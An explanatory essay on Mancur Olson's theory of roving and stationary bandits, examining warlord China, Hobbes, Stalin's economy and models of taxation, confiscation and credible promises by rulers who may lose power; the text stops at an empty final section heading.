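# Roving and stationary bandits, and whether secure power makes rulers far-sighted

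## Who are the roving and the stationary bandit?

The roving bandit and the stationary bandit are two characters in a theory of government that the American economist Mancur Olson set out in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes by force and moves on, so he has no stake in what his victims produce later. A stationary bandit holds a territory by force and takes from its people regularly, as a tax. Olson thought that most governments of any size began as stationary banditry. He also thought an autocrat, a ruler whom no court or assembly can overrule, treats his subjects better the longer he expects to rule them.

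Olson's theory began with a biography of Feng Yu-hsiang (Feng Yuxiang in the modern spelling), one of the army commanders, known as warlords, who held much of China in the 1920s. Warlords conquered a territory, appointed themselves its lords, taxed the people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Feng stood out because he used his army against bandits and had beaten the sizeable force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in his domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson wondered why they would prefer a warlord, who robbed them year after year, to a bandit who robbed them and left.

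### Olson's answer

Theft deprives people of their goods and also discourages them from producing more. A farmer who expects raiders to carry off the harvest has no reason to plant the next field. Where many bands raid the same villages, no band gains by holding back, because the next one will take whatever it leaves. So every band takes what it can find, the villagers produce little worth stealing, and the bandits soon become poor too.

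Now suppose that one band drives off the others and stays. Its leader takes a regular part of each harvest and lets nobody else take anything. The farmers then know that they will keep the rest, which gives them a reason to plant, and also to save and invest. If a village that fears raids grows 30 sacks of grain and a village that pays a regular tax grows 100, a leader who takes 40 of the 100 does better than a raider who takes all 30, and he can come back next year for another 40. (The figures are only illustrative. How high a tax he will choose is a separate calculation.)

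The same self-interest leads the stationary bandit to forbid murder and maiming, since every subject is a source of tax. He keeps other thieves out, and he pays for roads or courts wherever they raise taxable income by enough to repay him. Olson borrowed Adam Smith's image and called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand", because the bandit becomes a king and keeps the peace without intending to benefit anyone. Olson also objected to the phrase "predatory state". He thought such a ruler was more like a rancher, who waters and guards his cattle, than a wolf, which does nothing for the elk it hunts. But the rancher keeps cattle for what he can get out of them, and Olson's autocrat also takes as much as he can.

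The argument depends on two separate conditions. The bandit must have the territory to himself, and he must expect to keep it. A band that settles among rival thieves gains nothing by restraint, because the rivals will take whatever it leaves. Even a bandit with no rivals has no reason to spare the farmers' seed corn if he plans to move on in the autumn.

A bandit who has a territory to himself has what Olson called an *encompassing interest*, a stake in a society's total income large enough that he gains noticeably when the society prospers. A pickpocket in a city of a million people has no such stake, because his takings hardly change if his thefts make the city slightly poorer. A ruler who collects a third of every increase in his subjects' income also bears a third of any damage he does to it, so he will provide *public goods*, benefits such as order or roads that serve everyone in a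 territory, whoever pays for them.

Whether a ruler expects to keep the territory affects his *time horizon*, which is how far ahead he counts his own gains and losses when making a decision. The time horizon depends on his discount rate and his hazard. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a future gain loses value for the person deciding. At a rate of 5 per cent, 100 coins due in a year are worth about 95 coins today, and 100 coins due in ten years about 61. The *hazard* is the chance, per year, of losing power. A ruler who faces a hazard of one in five has only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten years, so at the same discount rate the 100 coins due in ten years are worth fewer than 7 to him today. He may be as patient by temperament as a secure ruler, but he will probably lose power before the coins arrive.

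A ruler in that position may gain more by confiscating an asset than by taxing the income from it. Olson wrote that when a ruler has no reason at all to consider what the society will produce later, his incentives are those of a roving bandit "and that is what he becomes". A change in his expectations is enough to cause this, even if he and his territory stay the same.

### Why people do not simply agree to keep the peace

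Order makes everyone richer, and Olson thought that small groups set it up by agreement, without a bandit, but that large groups cannot. Whoever helps to keep order bears the full cost of helping but receives only a share of the benefit. Suppose a night's watch costs a family 10 coins in lost sleep and work, and gives the whole group 1,000 coins' worth of safety. In a band of ten families, the family that keeps watch gets back 100 coins' worth. Among a hundred thousand families, it gets back a hundredth of a coin, so it doesn't keep watch. Families in a small band can also see who shirks and stop cooperating with them, which gives each family another reason to do its part.

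Hunter-gatherer bands of about 50 to 100 people fit this picture. Many have no chief and decide by consensus, and a band that disagrees too sharply splits up. Conquest also brings little gain at that stage, because a captive who hunts and gathers produces too little beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. With farming, populations became too large to govern by consensus and produced crops worth taking. According to Olson, nobody has ever found a large society that got its order through an agreement among its individual members.

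Some economists reject this. Yu, Chen and Lai (2017), in *The Demand and Supply of Protection*, treat protection as a service that people choose and pay for, and argue that peasants had a say in who ruled them. Their main example is Feng. He recalled that a whole village came out to welcome him and many of its young men joined his army. When the Peking government dismissed him in 1918, his 9,500 soldiers swore to fight for nobody else, and the government gave way. These episodes are good evidence that a warlord needs willing followers, but they fall well short of showing a contract among strangers, because an armed leader was already there for people to rally to. The village story is also weaker evidence because it comes from Feng's own autobiography.

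### Does the Chinese case bear the weight?

Yu and colleagues call the example "ahistorical", a criticism that weakens the example more than the theory. Feng fought White Wolf in 1914, several years before he became a warlord, as an officer under another general's command. By his own account, his troops fired 200,000 rounds in one battle and inflicted 200 casualties, and he claimed no credit for suppressing White Wolf.

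According to The China Project's *White Wolf* (2022), Bai Lang, known as White Wolf, turned to banditry around the revolution of 1911, led more than 20,000 men across five provinces at his peak, and died in August 1914. A folk song praised him for robbing the rich and helping the poor, and in one attack in Anhui province, which killed more than 500 people, he ordered his men to spare labourers and artisans. But foreign newspapers described ruthless murder and burning, and after his troops massacred Muslims in the town of Taozhou, local people joined the hunt for him. Villagers' opinions of him must have depended a good deal on who they were. Nobody ever had to choose between his raids and the taxes of Feng, a warlord of the 1920s, because the two did not overlap.

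Feng did not stay in one place either. Contemporaries nicknamed his force the "Flying Army", and he remained no more than two years at Changde, where a superior had stationed him. Yu and colleagues report that in 1921, short of money and without an office from which to raise any, he had his troops stop a train and seize the government revenue on board. Olson writes in a footnote to his own paper that when war makes it uncertain which territory a ruler will hold, the ruler's time horizon for each territory shortens, even if he is confident of ruling somewhere, and that complete uncertainty amounts to roving banditry. By that standard, Feng was closer to a roving bandit than a stationary one. His good reputation with civilians may have a simpler explanation in his troops' conduct. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *A Tale of Two Warlords*, they were highly disciplined, paid for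 what they requisitioned and rarely abused anyone.

Other warlords would have been better examples for Olson. Yu and colleagues name only two who were not especially mobile. One of them, Zhang Zuolin, ruled Manchuria during a period of rapid industrialisation, the one possible exception to the economic harm that historians generally blame on warlords. Olson's theory predicts such growth under a stationary ruler, although Manchuria also had foreign railways and capital. Zhang Zongchang (no relation), who governed Shandong province from 1925 to 1928, is evidence against the theory. The Association for Asian Studies article describes a ruined local economy, a school system that had collapsed by 1927 for lack of funds, and a provincial currency printed until it was nearly worthless.

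Zhang Zongchang held one province for three years and still plundered it. A defender of the theory can reply, perhaps rightly, that he never expected to last, since a rival had already chased him out of Shanghai. But if the only sign of a ruler's short horizon is that he plundered, the theory can fit any case. A fair test needs a measure of what rulers expected that does not depend on how they behaved. The Chinese case has no such measure, so it illustrates the theory's logic but should not count as evidence for it.

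### Older versions of the idea

Olson had come across a rough version of his argument as a student. In a 1958 study of a poor village in southern Italy, the political scientist Edward Banfield quoted a local monarchist who said that a king owns his country and looks after it as a householder does: "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". The remark conflicted with Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not dismiss it. He eventually replied that a king is like someone who owns everything in the country, including the people's labour, and can therefore charge a monopolist's price for all of it.

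The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had made the monarchist's case three centuries earlier, in *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes assumed that whoever governs will usually put his own interest first when it conflicts with the public's. He therefore preferred the government that joins the two most closely, and argued that "in monarchy the private interest is the same with the public". He reasoned that no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are too poor or too divided to fight a war. Such a king has what Olson called an encompassing interest. Hobbes admitted that a monarch might still strip a subject of everything to enrich a favourite, but replied that assemblies do the same. He also wanted a settled right of succession, an "artificial eternity", so that a ruler's death would not return the country to civil war. Olson added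 that dynasties are also valuable because a king who cares about his heirs has a longer horizon.

Two ancient fables resemble this idea but mostly differ from it. In Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, the storyteller Aesop defends a politician on trial for his life on the island of Samos. He describes a fox trapped in a gully and covered in ticks. A hedgehog offers to pick them off, but the fox declines because these ticks are full and now draw little blood, while new ones would arrive hungry and drink what is left. Aesop tells the Samians that the politician is already rich and that his successors would be poor.

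In *The Antiquities of the Jews*, Josephus says the Roman emperor Tiberius told a similar tale to explain why he left provincial governors in their posts for so long. In it, a wounded man asks a passer-by not to brush the flies from his sores. Tiberius sent only two governors to Judea in twenty-two years. Josephus presents these long terms as part of Tiberius's general taste for delay, so the concern for the provincials may have been an excuse.

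A stationary bandit takes less because he expects to be there next year, whereas ticks and flies ease off because they are full. If expectations govern behaviour, a governor who has held his post for ten years and knows he must leave next month should be more dangerous than a newcomer appointed for life, because he has nothing left to wait for. He should be the gentler of the two if rulers ease off when they are full. Tenure can mean the time a ruler has already held power or the time he expects to hold it, and only the expected time matters to Olson's argument. Olson's autocrats never fill up, because the appetite for armies, prestige and new territory has no limit, unlike a person's need for food and shelter.

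Josephus, writing in the first century, reports that Tiberius gave both explanations. Besides telling the story of the flies, Tiberius said that governors who hold office briefly, and cannot tell when they will lose it, are in more of a hurry "to fleece the people". Olson makes the same point about short horizons.

The theory makes two claims that need separate tests. The first is that a ruler who thinks he may soon fall will plunder, taking more and building less than he would if he felt safe. The second is that a ruler who fears no rival will stop plundering and will tax with restraint, protect his subjects and invest in what they produce. Evidence for the first claim cannot settle the second, because a ruler who plunders when he is frightened may have other reasons to keep his subjects poor when he is safe. Such evidence is nevertheless often taken to settle both.

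## How much does a secure ruler take and build?

In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) worked out mathematically what a stationary bandit does when he has no fear of losing power. The ruler chooses how heavily to tax and how much to spend on public goods, and he cares only about the money left over for himself. McGuire (2015) restated the model in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, making explicit that the ruler holds power indefinitely and spends nothing on holding it. The model has no time dimension, so it doesn't show how the ruler would change if he became less secure.

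### The tax rate

Suppose that a country's potential income, meaning what its people would produce if nobody taxed them, is 40 times the square root of G, where G is the number of coins the ruler spends each year on public goods. The square root makes each extra coin less useful than the one before. Spending 25 coins gives a potential income of 200, and it takes 100 coins to double that. Taxes discourage work and investment, so suppose also that a tax rate t leaves only the fraction 1 − t of potential income produced. Actual income is then

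Y = 40 × (1 − t) × √G

and the ruler collects t × Y.

If the ruler spends 25 on public goods, a tax of 30 per cent results in an income of 140 and brings him 42. A tax of 70 per cent also brings him 42, because income falls to 60. He collects the most by taxing at 50 per cent, which results in an income of 100 and brings him 50. However much he spends on public goods, he chooses this same rate, because revenue is proportional to t × (1 − t), where t is the tax rate, and this is largest when t is one half.

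Olson credited the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and long before him the Arab historian Ibn Khaldun, with seeing that as the tax rate increases, revenue first rises and then falls. Olson thought that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain had collected all they could, and that the Roman Empire ended up at or past the peak. He didn't estimate where the peak lay for any of them, so these are examples of very heavy taxation that only loosely support the exact prediction.

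### The reciprocal rule

At a tax rate of one half, the ruler collects 10 × √G and spends G. He nets 24 whether he spends 16 and collects 40 or spends 36 and collects 60. He nets the most, 25, by spending 25 and collecting 50, and his subjects keep the other 50.

In McGuire and Olson's model, he stops there because he takes half of any increase in national income. The last coin he spends raises that income by two coins, so he gets exactly one back. In general, a ruler spends until the last coin raises national income by one divided by his share, so a ruler who takes a third stops when the last coin adds three. Such rulers leave many worthwhile projects undone. A bridge that cost 10 coins and raised income by 15 would benefit the country, but a ruler who takes half would get only 7.5 and would not build it.

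Now let the same people govern themselves and tax only to pay for public goods, so that t × Y equals G. Putting that into the formula for income gives √G = 40 × t × (1 − t), and what people keep after tax comes to 1,600 × t × (1 − t)³. They keep about 164 at a tax rate of 20 per cent, 168.75 at 25 per cent and about 165 at 30 per cent. The best rate is one quarter. It pays for 56.25 coins' worth of public goods and gives an income of 225. (This community also stops when the last coin adds two to income. Nobody pockets the difference, but raising another coin in tax would discourage some production.)

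Roving bandits in effect tax all income and build no public goods, so income is zero. The stationary bandit's subjects are 50 coins better off than they would be among roving bandits, but 118.75 coins worse off than if they governed themselves. The ruler gets only 25 of those 118.75 coins. The country never produces the rest, partly because the higher tax discourages work and partly because he builds less than half as much as his subjects would.

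### Why a majority takes less

McGuire and Olson proved that a majority with the power to tax everyone and give itself the surplus takes less than an autocrat would, provided its members also earn their living in the market.

If the autocrat cut his tax from 50 to 49 per cent while still spending 25 on public goods, income would rise from 100 to 102 but his revenue would fall from 50 to 49.98, so he leaves the rate alone. A ruling majority that earns half of all market income would lose the same 0.02 in revenue, but its members' after-tax earnings would rise from 25 to about 26. It would therefore make the cut and look for further cuts.

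McGuire writes the ruling group's share of national income as

S = F + (1 − F) × t

where F is the fraction of market income that its members earn. An autocrat with no earnings has an F of zero, so his share is just the tax rate. As F rises, the group loses more from any tax that discourages production, and the tax rate it prefers falls. In the running example, a ruling group that earns a fifth of market income sets the tax at 37.5 per cent. At an F of one third it sets the tax at 25 per cent, spends all of it on public goods and keeps no surplus. Any group with a larger F does the same. McGuire and Olson call such a group "super-encompassing", because it governs as the whole community would even though it could exploit everyone outside it.

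| Who rules | Tax rate | Public goods | Income | Producers keep after tax | Rulers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roving bandits | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure autocrat | 50% | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Group earning a fifth of market income | 37.5% | 39.1 | 156.3 | 97.7 | 19.5 |
| Group earning a third or more, or the whole community | 25% | 56.25 | 225 | 168.75 | 0 |

The ruling group in the last row needs only a third of market income. Woodruff (2001), reviewing Olson's last book, *Power and Prosperity* (2000), objects that such a group need not be a majority. A small clique of oligarchs would qualify if it earned enough, and so would one very rich person. Woodruff also asks why Olson assumed that autocrats have no market income, when the businesses of dictators' relatives are notorious.

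Both points are right. The theorem therefore shows that rulers hold back when they own a large part of the economy they tax, however they came to power. It also depends on everyone, including the rulers, paying the same tax rate. If a majority could tax only the minority, its only direct loss when the minority produced less would be tax revenue, so it would treat the minority much as an autocrat treats his subjects.

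### Real democracies have bigger governments

The blog post *An Olsonian puzzle* tests the prediction by comparing government spending with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index in 162 countries. Contrary to the prediction, more democratic governments spend more. In a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend roughly 24.5 per cent of national income and a completely democratic one 37.5 per cent. Tax burdens show the same pattern.

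The theory concerns what rulers take for themselves, and official budgets are a poor guide to that. In the example, the autocrat and the self-governing community each spend a quarter of national income on public goods, but the autocrat also keeps another quarter. If the autocrat took that quarter off-budget, through state companies or a private account, the two governments would look the same size. A ruler can also take wealth by confiscation or by printing money, neither of which counts as a tax.

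That could hide an autocrat's surplus, but it doesn't explain why democracies spend so much more. The remaining gap more likely exists because democracies tax people to pay for pensions, health care and other benefits that go back to citizens. The model omits these benefits, since its government spends only on public goods that raise production and on payments to the ruling group.

Olson's explanation was less flattering: narrow interests often get their way in democracies. He therefore warned against concluding that democracies must redistribute less than dictatorships. By the reciprocal rule, a lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income gains from pushing for favours until the cost to society is a hundred times what the lobby receives. Olson still thought that no democratic leader could extract the largest possible surplus for personal use, as an autocrat can.

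These replies are reasonable, but they mean that total taxation is hardly evidence for or against the theory, since much of an autocrat's taking may be hidden and much democratic spending may go to lobbies. The figures are evidence against a cruder version of the theory, in which every autocrat openly taxes at the revenue-maximising rate. If revenue peaks at a rate anywhere near one half, autocracies that spend about a quarter of national income are either taking a great deal off the books or taxing well below that rate.

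### Stalin's way past the limit

The autocrat in the example stops at 50 per cent because he taxes every coin at the same rate. People decide whether to work an extra hour by what they will keep from it, so a ruler who taxed the first hours of work heavily and the last ones lightly could collect more while discouraging less work. In *Power and Prosperity*, Olson argued that Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in 1953, had found a way to do this.

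By Woodruff's account of the book, Stalin first nationalised all industry so that its receipts could pay for investment. Olson argued that people kept working because of the wage system. Workers were paid by the piece, and basic goods were expensive. A worker had to produce a great deal just to eat, and the state in effect took most of the value of that output. It took much less of anything produced beyond that. Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is Now Online* attributes the extra work to two effects. Low basic pay left people too poor to take much leisure, and the light tax on extra output gave them a further reason to work.

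McGuire reaches a similar result in theory. If taxing people makes them poor enough to work longer hours, roads and machines become more productive, and a selfish autocrat may build more than a perfectly benevolent government would. If he can also demand a fixed amount from his subjects regardless of what they produce, he takes as much as he can without making them so badly off that he loses power.

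In the running example, suppose the ruler leaves his subjects the same 50 coins as before and takes the rest as a fixed levy. Because the levy does not depend on how much anyone produces, it discourages nothing, and the country produces its full potential of 40 × √G. The ruler gets the whole benefit of any public good because he can raise the levy to match. He therefore keeps spending until the last coin adds only one coin to income, which happens when G is 400. Income is then 800, and he nets 350 instead of 25. He makes every worthwhile investment, but his subjects gain nothing from it because they still have 50 coins. No actual government, including Stalin's, could impose a levy that discourages nothing.

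Olson thought this kind of taxation "practically impossible when the same laws apply to everyone". Woodruff replies that it is easy. A tax on food takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, and the United States at the time charged social security tax only on the first $80,000 or so of a person's income. Other rulers could use milder versions of Stalin's method without his police.

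### What the Soviet archives add

Soviet investment rose about as steeply as Olson's account would suggest. Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, report that between 1928 and 1937 Stalin moved nearly 30 per cent of national output from private consumption to investment and government purchases. The share of output invested doubled.

Gregory and Harrison also found evidence that Stalin knew there was a limit to how far he could cut wages. In their model, workers stop making any effort if pay falls below a certain level, and make the most effort at a wage they consider fair. A ruler who wants the largest surplus pays something in between, where a further cut in wages would lose him more output than it saved. An autocrat makes the same calculation when he sets a tax rate, but with income in place of effort. Stalin personally ordered consumer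 goods to cities where productivity was falling, and in 1933 and 1937 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reduced planned investment. Gregory and Harrison concluded that these were not acts of generosity, given how calculating Stalin was in other matters. The Politburo probably worked by rules of thumb, since none of its members had training in economics.

Stalin's long time horizon gave him a reason to keep the peasants productive, but he badly misjudged how much grain he could safely take from them. From late 1929 the state forced peasants onto collective farms, partly to get more grain to support industry. Harvests collapsed while the state took a larger share of them, and in 1932–33 millions starved. The state punished people, in some cases with death, for taking food from the farms where they worked. Gregory and Harrison cite earlier calculations suggesting that collective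 farming probably never yielded the investment surplus Stalin wanted.

It is also unclear how secure Stalin was. Gregory's *The Political Economy of Stalinism* (2004) describes him as first among equals after 1929 and as undisputed master only from the mid-1930s, when the investment drive was already well under way. He reacted to even small political threats with fear and panic. Gregory compares Olson's stationary bandit with several other models of the Soviet dictatorship, including a "selfish dictator" who spends resources on buying loyalty and crushing rivals even when the economy suffers. The stationary bandit and the selfish dictator can be hard to tell apart, since either would put trusted allies in charge of the most important industries. The purges of 1937–38, in which Stalin killed many of his officers and managers shortly before a major war, are hard to explain as an investment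 in future output. Gregory and Harrison attribute them to his fear of internal enemies.

Fear of foreign armies may also explain some of Stalin's investment. Gregory points out that rapid industrialisation was the stationary bandit's best strategy in a backward country surrounded by hostile capitalist states. A ruler with no rivals abroad would not have that reason to build.

Olson thought the system eventually decayed from below. Murrell and Olson, in *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies*, found that planned economies did relatively well in the early postwar years, given how far they had to catch up, and then fell behind. They argued that subordinates gradually learned to collude and hide information from the centre. Woodruff disputes this history, because ministries were already lobbying and firms were already trading outside the plan in the 1930s.

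So Stalin is a poor test of whether security makes a ruler look ahead, but better evidence of what a ruler does once he has a long time horizon. When his government sent food to the factories or cut back its investment plans, it was usually because hungry or angry workers were producing less. McGuire and Olson's secure autocrat spares his subjects for the same reason. He stops raising taxes only when a higher rate would bring in less, and the theory gives him no reason to hold back if he can take more without reducing output.

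## Why would a ruler who may soon fall plunder?

A ruler who may fall has to choose between a large sum now and a smaller one every year, a choice that McGuire and Olson's autocrat never faces because he cannot lose power. By Olson's test, such a ruler gains from *confiscation*, seizing an asset instead of taxing the income from it, if the asset is worth more than the tax he expects to collect from it during the rest of his rule. Suppose a mill would sell for 60 coins and brings him 3 coins a year in tax. If he cares only about the coming year, he compares 3 with 60 and takes the mill. If he expects to rule for another 40 years, he can expect 120 coins in tax, but he has to discount the later payments before comparing the total with 60.

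### Fear of falling works like impatience

Take a ruler who nets N coins a year and has a discount rate of r and a hazard of h. Assume that he collects his taxes at the end of each year and that any coup comes just afterwards. Let V be what his position is worth to him today. A year from now he will have N coins and a 1 − h chance of still holding a position worth V. Discounting that by one year gives

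V = (N + (1 − h) × V) / (1 + r)

which simplifies to

V = N / (r + h)

The hazard of losing power adds to a ruler's discount rate. A ruler with a discount rate of 3 per cent and a hazard of 10 per cent values future revenue exactly as much as a ruler with no risk of falling and a discount rate of 13 per cent. An observer therefore couldn't tell from their taxes which ruler feared losing power and which was merely impatient.

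The secure autocrat in the running example nets 25 coins a year. Suppose he could instead seize the country's capital for a single gain of 300 coins, after which nobody would produce anything he could take. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, restraint is worth 833 coins if he is fully secure, so he leaves the capital alone. If his hazard of losing power is 10 per cent, restraint is worth only 192 coins, and he seizes it. Seizure becomes the better choice once r + h exceeds 25/300, which means a hazard above about 5.3 per cent. If the hazard stays constant, a ruler's expected tenure is one divided by the hazard, or about 19 years at this threshold.

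This ruler would plunder even if he expected to last another 15 years, so a ruler can have a roving bandit's incentives long before he expects to lose power. For comparison, *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996) puts the chance of a coup attempt, successful or not, at 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year and below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth.

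The threshold depends heavily on how much the ruler can sell the seized capital for. Herds die, machinery breaks down when the people who understand it leave, and buyers offer little if they think the next ruler will confiscate what they bought.

| Coins raised by seizing the capital | Hazard above which the ruler seizes it | Expected tenure at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 4.5 years |
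| 200 | 9.5% | 10.5 years |
| 300 | 5.3% | 19 years |
| 600 | 1.2% | 86 years |

If the capital would fetch more than 833 coins, even a ruler who could never fall would take it.

### Why a secure ruler leaves the mill alone

Olson's test compares the tax from an asset with the asset's value, but leaves out what the asset earns after the ruler seizes it. The mill that pays 3 coins in tax might earn 6 before tax. If the ruler seizes it and finds someone to run it just as well, he collects 6 coins a year instead of 3 for as long as he rules. He gains however likely he is to fall, so if nothing else changed, even a perfectly secure ruler would seize the mill.

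If the ruler seized a mill, the owners of other mills would see it and stop repairing theirs, nobody would build new ones, and he would lose the tax on all of that. His restraint therefore depends on investment that other people have yet to make. *Ruling elites' rotation and asset ownership* (Polishchuk and Syunyaev, 2015) models a country with a fixed stock of assets and no investment. In this model, a ruling group that is certain to keep power takes all the income from everyone else's assets, since nobody can respond by investing less.

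A ruler therefore has less reason for restraint if some of his income would continue after a seizure. Suppose that 10 of his 25 coins a year come from a silver mine that would produce as much after a seizure as before. Plunder then puts only the other 15 coins a year at risk, and he switches to it once the hazard rises above 2 per cent, which corresponds to an expected tenure of 50 years. If the mine provides more than 16 of the 25 coins, he seizes the capital, worth 300 coins, however secure he is.

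The economists Besley and Ghatak reach the same result in a model where part of the country's income comes from natural resources. They link this result to a study of the oil industry from 1960 to 2002, which found that governments were more likely to nationalise oil companies when prices were high and institutions were weak. But a high oil price also makes the companies more valuable to seize, so the finding fits Olson's simpler test equally well.

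### Coins, debts and paper money

Olson thought that a ruler with a short horizon would also debase the coinage, refuse to pay his debts and print money. Each brings in money now but costs him revenue later. A king might call in 1,000 silver coins, melt them down and strike 1,250 coins with a fifth less silver in each. He returns 1,000 to their owners and keeps 250. Once merchants weigh the new coins, they raise their prices, and people are slower to trust his next issue. A king who owes 1,000 coins can also gain by refusing to repay them, if he can manage without lenders afterwards.

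Grossman and Van Huyck (1984), in *Seigniorage, Inflation, and Reputation*, worked out the case of paper money. A government that prints money to buy things in effect taxes everyone who holds money. People hold less money when inflation is high, so there is a steady inflation rate that brings in the most revenue year after year. A government can raise more than that for a short time by printing faster than people expect. In their model, inflation settles at the revenue-maximising rate or the government's discount rate (adjusted for growth), whichever is higher. Their example of a government with a high discount rate is one fighting a war that threatens its survival.

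A government gains from a surprise burst of money printing only if people are slow to react. If they notice and get rid of their money immediately, the government in the model has no reason to exceed the revenue-maximising rate. Similarly, mills and orchards are tempting to seize partly because their owners cannot move them when they hear that the ruler is in trouble.

It is hard to show that any real government has gone past the peak. Grossman and Van Huyck cite estimates of the revenue-maximising inflation rate that range from 5 per cent a year to about 150 per cent a month. Actual inflation is usually below the revenue-maximising rate. They explain this by adding a dislike of inflation to the model.

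### Promises that no court can enforce

A ruler who expects to last wants his subjects to believe that he will never confiscate anything, because they will then invest more and pay more tax. Olson pointed out that an autocrat cannot guarantee this, because no judge can hold him to his word. Even if he means to keep it, his subjects know that a plot or an illness could shorten his time horizon, and that his successor's might be shorter. Olson admitted that his model was too optimistic here, because it assumed that an autocrat has an indefinitely long horizon and that his subjects believe he does.

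The formula for the value of the ruler's position also applies to his subjects' investments. Suppose a mill costs 60 coins to build and earns its owner 3 coins a year after tax. To someone with a discount rate of 4 per cent, a mill that nobody will ever seize is worth 3/0.04, or 75 coins, so he builds it. If he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the ruler will seize it, it is worth 3/0.06, or 50 coins, so he doesn't. The ruler then loses the tax the mill would have paid, even if he never intended to seize it.

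Suspicion of this kind can bring on the plunder that people fear. If it cuts the ruler's net revenue from 25 coins a year to 20 while 300 coins' worth of older capital is still standing, he has less to lose by seizing that capital. The switch then comes at a hazard of 3.7 per cent instead of 5.3. (In the long run the old capital wears out and there is less to seize, but a ruler who may soon fall will not wait for that.)

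Olson thought that lasting democracies avoid such plunder even though their leaders often have shorter terms than autocrats. People there set up trusts for their great-grandchildren because they expect the courts to enforce the trusts whoever is in office. On this view, a leader's time horizon matters most where only the leader's self-interest protects property.

### How high a tax must be before anyone believes it

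A ruler whom no court can bind may still refrain from plunder to protect his reputation. Grossman and Noh (1988), in *Proprietary Public Finance, Political Competition, and Reputation*, calculated when this concern is enough to make him keep his word. In their model, the ruler announces a tax rate each season, and people decide how much to produce for the market. Once they have produced it, he can keep to the announced rate or take everything. If he ever takes everything, people expect him to do so again and switch permanently to work he cannot tax.

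Suppose people produce 100 coins' worth of goods. A ruler who takes everything gets 100 coins once. If he keeps to a tax rate of t, he collects 100 × t each season. If his hazard, or chance of falling, is h per season, he can expect to collect the tax 1/h times. The model has no discounting apart from this risk, so keeping his word is worth 100 × t/h, which is at least 100 only if t is at least h. The lowest tax people will believe is therefore equal to the hazard. If a ruler with a hazard of 30 per cent announces a tax of 10 per cent, people ignore the promise because they know he would gain by breaking it.

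An insecure ruler thus has to tax heavily to be credible, and the tax may have to be so high that it raises less than a lower one would. In the running example, with potential income at 200 coins and leaving aside the cost of public goods, revenue peaks at a tax of 50 per cent. A ruler with a hazard of 70 per cent cannot credibly promise that rate. If people believed him, they would produce 100 coins' worth, and he would seize it all because keeping his word would be worth only 50/0.7, or about 71 coins. If he announces 70 per cent instead, they produce only 60 and he collects 42, but he no longer gains by cheating. Both sides would do better under the 50 per cent tax, with the ruler collecting 50 coins and his subjects keeping 50 instead of 18, but nobody would believe his promise. A ruler with no chance of surviving the season cannot make any credible promise, so people produce nothing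 for the market and he collects nothing.

These hazards are far higher than the 5.3 per cent at which the ruler in the earlier example began to plunder, because the ruler in Grossman and Noh's model has less to take. Nobody in their model can store output, so cheating gains him only one season's production, whereas the capital in the earlier example was worth twelve years of the ruler's net revenue. In *Taxing Capital to Protect It*, Lukyanov and Ly (2026) study a similar choice in which only the current return on a project is at risk. They note that if the ruler could also seize a lasting asset, its value would add to his gain. A ruler may therefore be secure enough for farmers to plant wheat but not for anyone to build a mill.

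Grossman and Noh's result also depends on how long people distrust a ruler who breaks his promise on taxes. If they trusted him again after one lost season, a ruler with a 10 per cent hazard of losing power could not credibly promise a tax below about 53 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if they never trusted him again. The model includes rulers who lower taxes to stay popular, but even they cannot credibly promise a tax below the minimum.

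In later models, people are also unsure what sort of ruler they have. In *Political Predation and Economic Development*, by Azam, Bates and Biais, citizens cannot tell a benevolent government from an opportunistic one that is waiting to plunder. With each period of restraint they grow more confident, and more of them move into the modern part of the economy. A single act of predation ruins the government's reputation, and the economy collapses. It stays that way unless the citizens can overthrow the government and try another.

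Lukyanov and Ly find that a higher tax on capital can sometimes encourage investment, because it leaves the ruler less to seize. This works only if the tax goes into a public account that he cannot raid. Olson's autocrat can raid any account in the country, so the remedy requires an independent institution to protect the money, and the problem arises because he faces no such institution.

Britain after the revolution of 1689 is the usual example of a state that made its promises believable. It could borrow large sums at low interest because lenders trusted it to repay. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave most of the credit to a stronger Parliament, in which property owners were heavily represented. Grossman (2000), in *The state*, replies that this would not have been enough alone. The new regime also had broad support at home, and William III's victory over the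 deposed James II at the Boyne in 1690 removed the main threat from outside, so lenders could expect the regime to last. Since Parliament gained its power and the regime became secure at almost the same time, the British case cannot show how much each mattered.

### Rulers who expect to need the courts

A ruler who expects to fall may have a reason to strengthen property rights, because they would protect his own assets after he loses power. Polishchuk and Syunyaev model this with two elite groups that alternate in power. Changes to the rules take effect after a delay, so each group makes rules that it may later have to live under. A group chooses full protection of property if its share of the country's assets plus the probability that it will be out of power when the rules take effect exceeds one.

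This is a real objection to the claim that insecure rulers always plunder, but the condition is hard to meet. In the model, two groups take turns in power, and the ruling group's chance of being out of power on any given future date never quite reaches one half. A group must therefore own more than half of the country's assets before it protects property fully, though it may protect property partially when it owns less. The next rulers must also leave the old rules in force for a while. A dictator who expects his successors to strip him of everything gains little from good courts, and may do better to take what he can and move it abroad.

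### What an heir is worth

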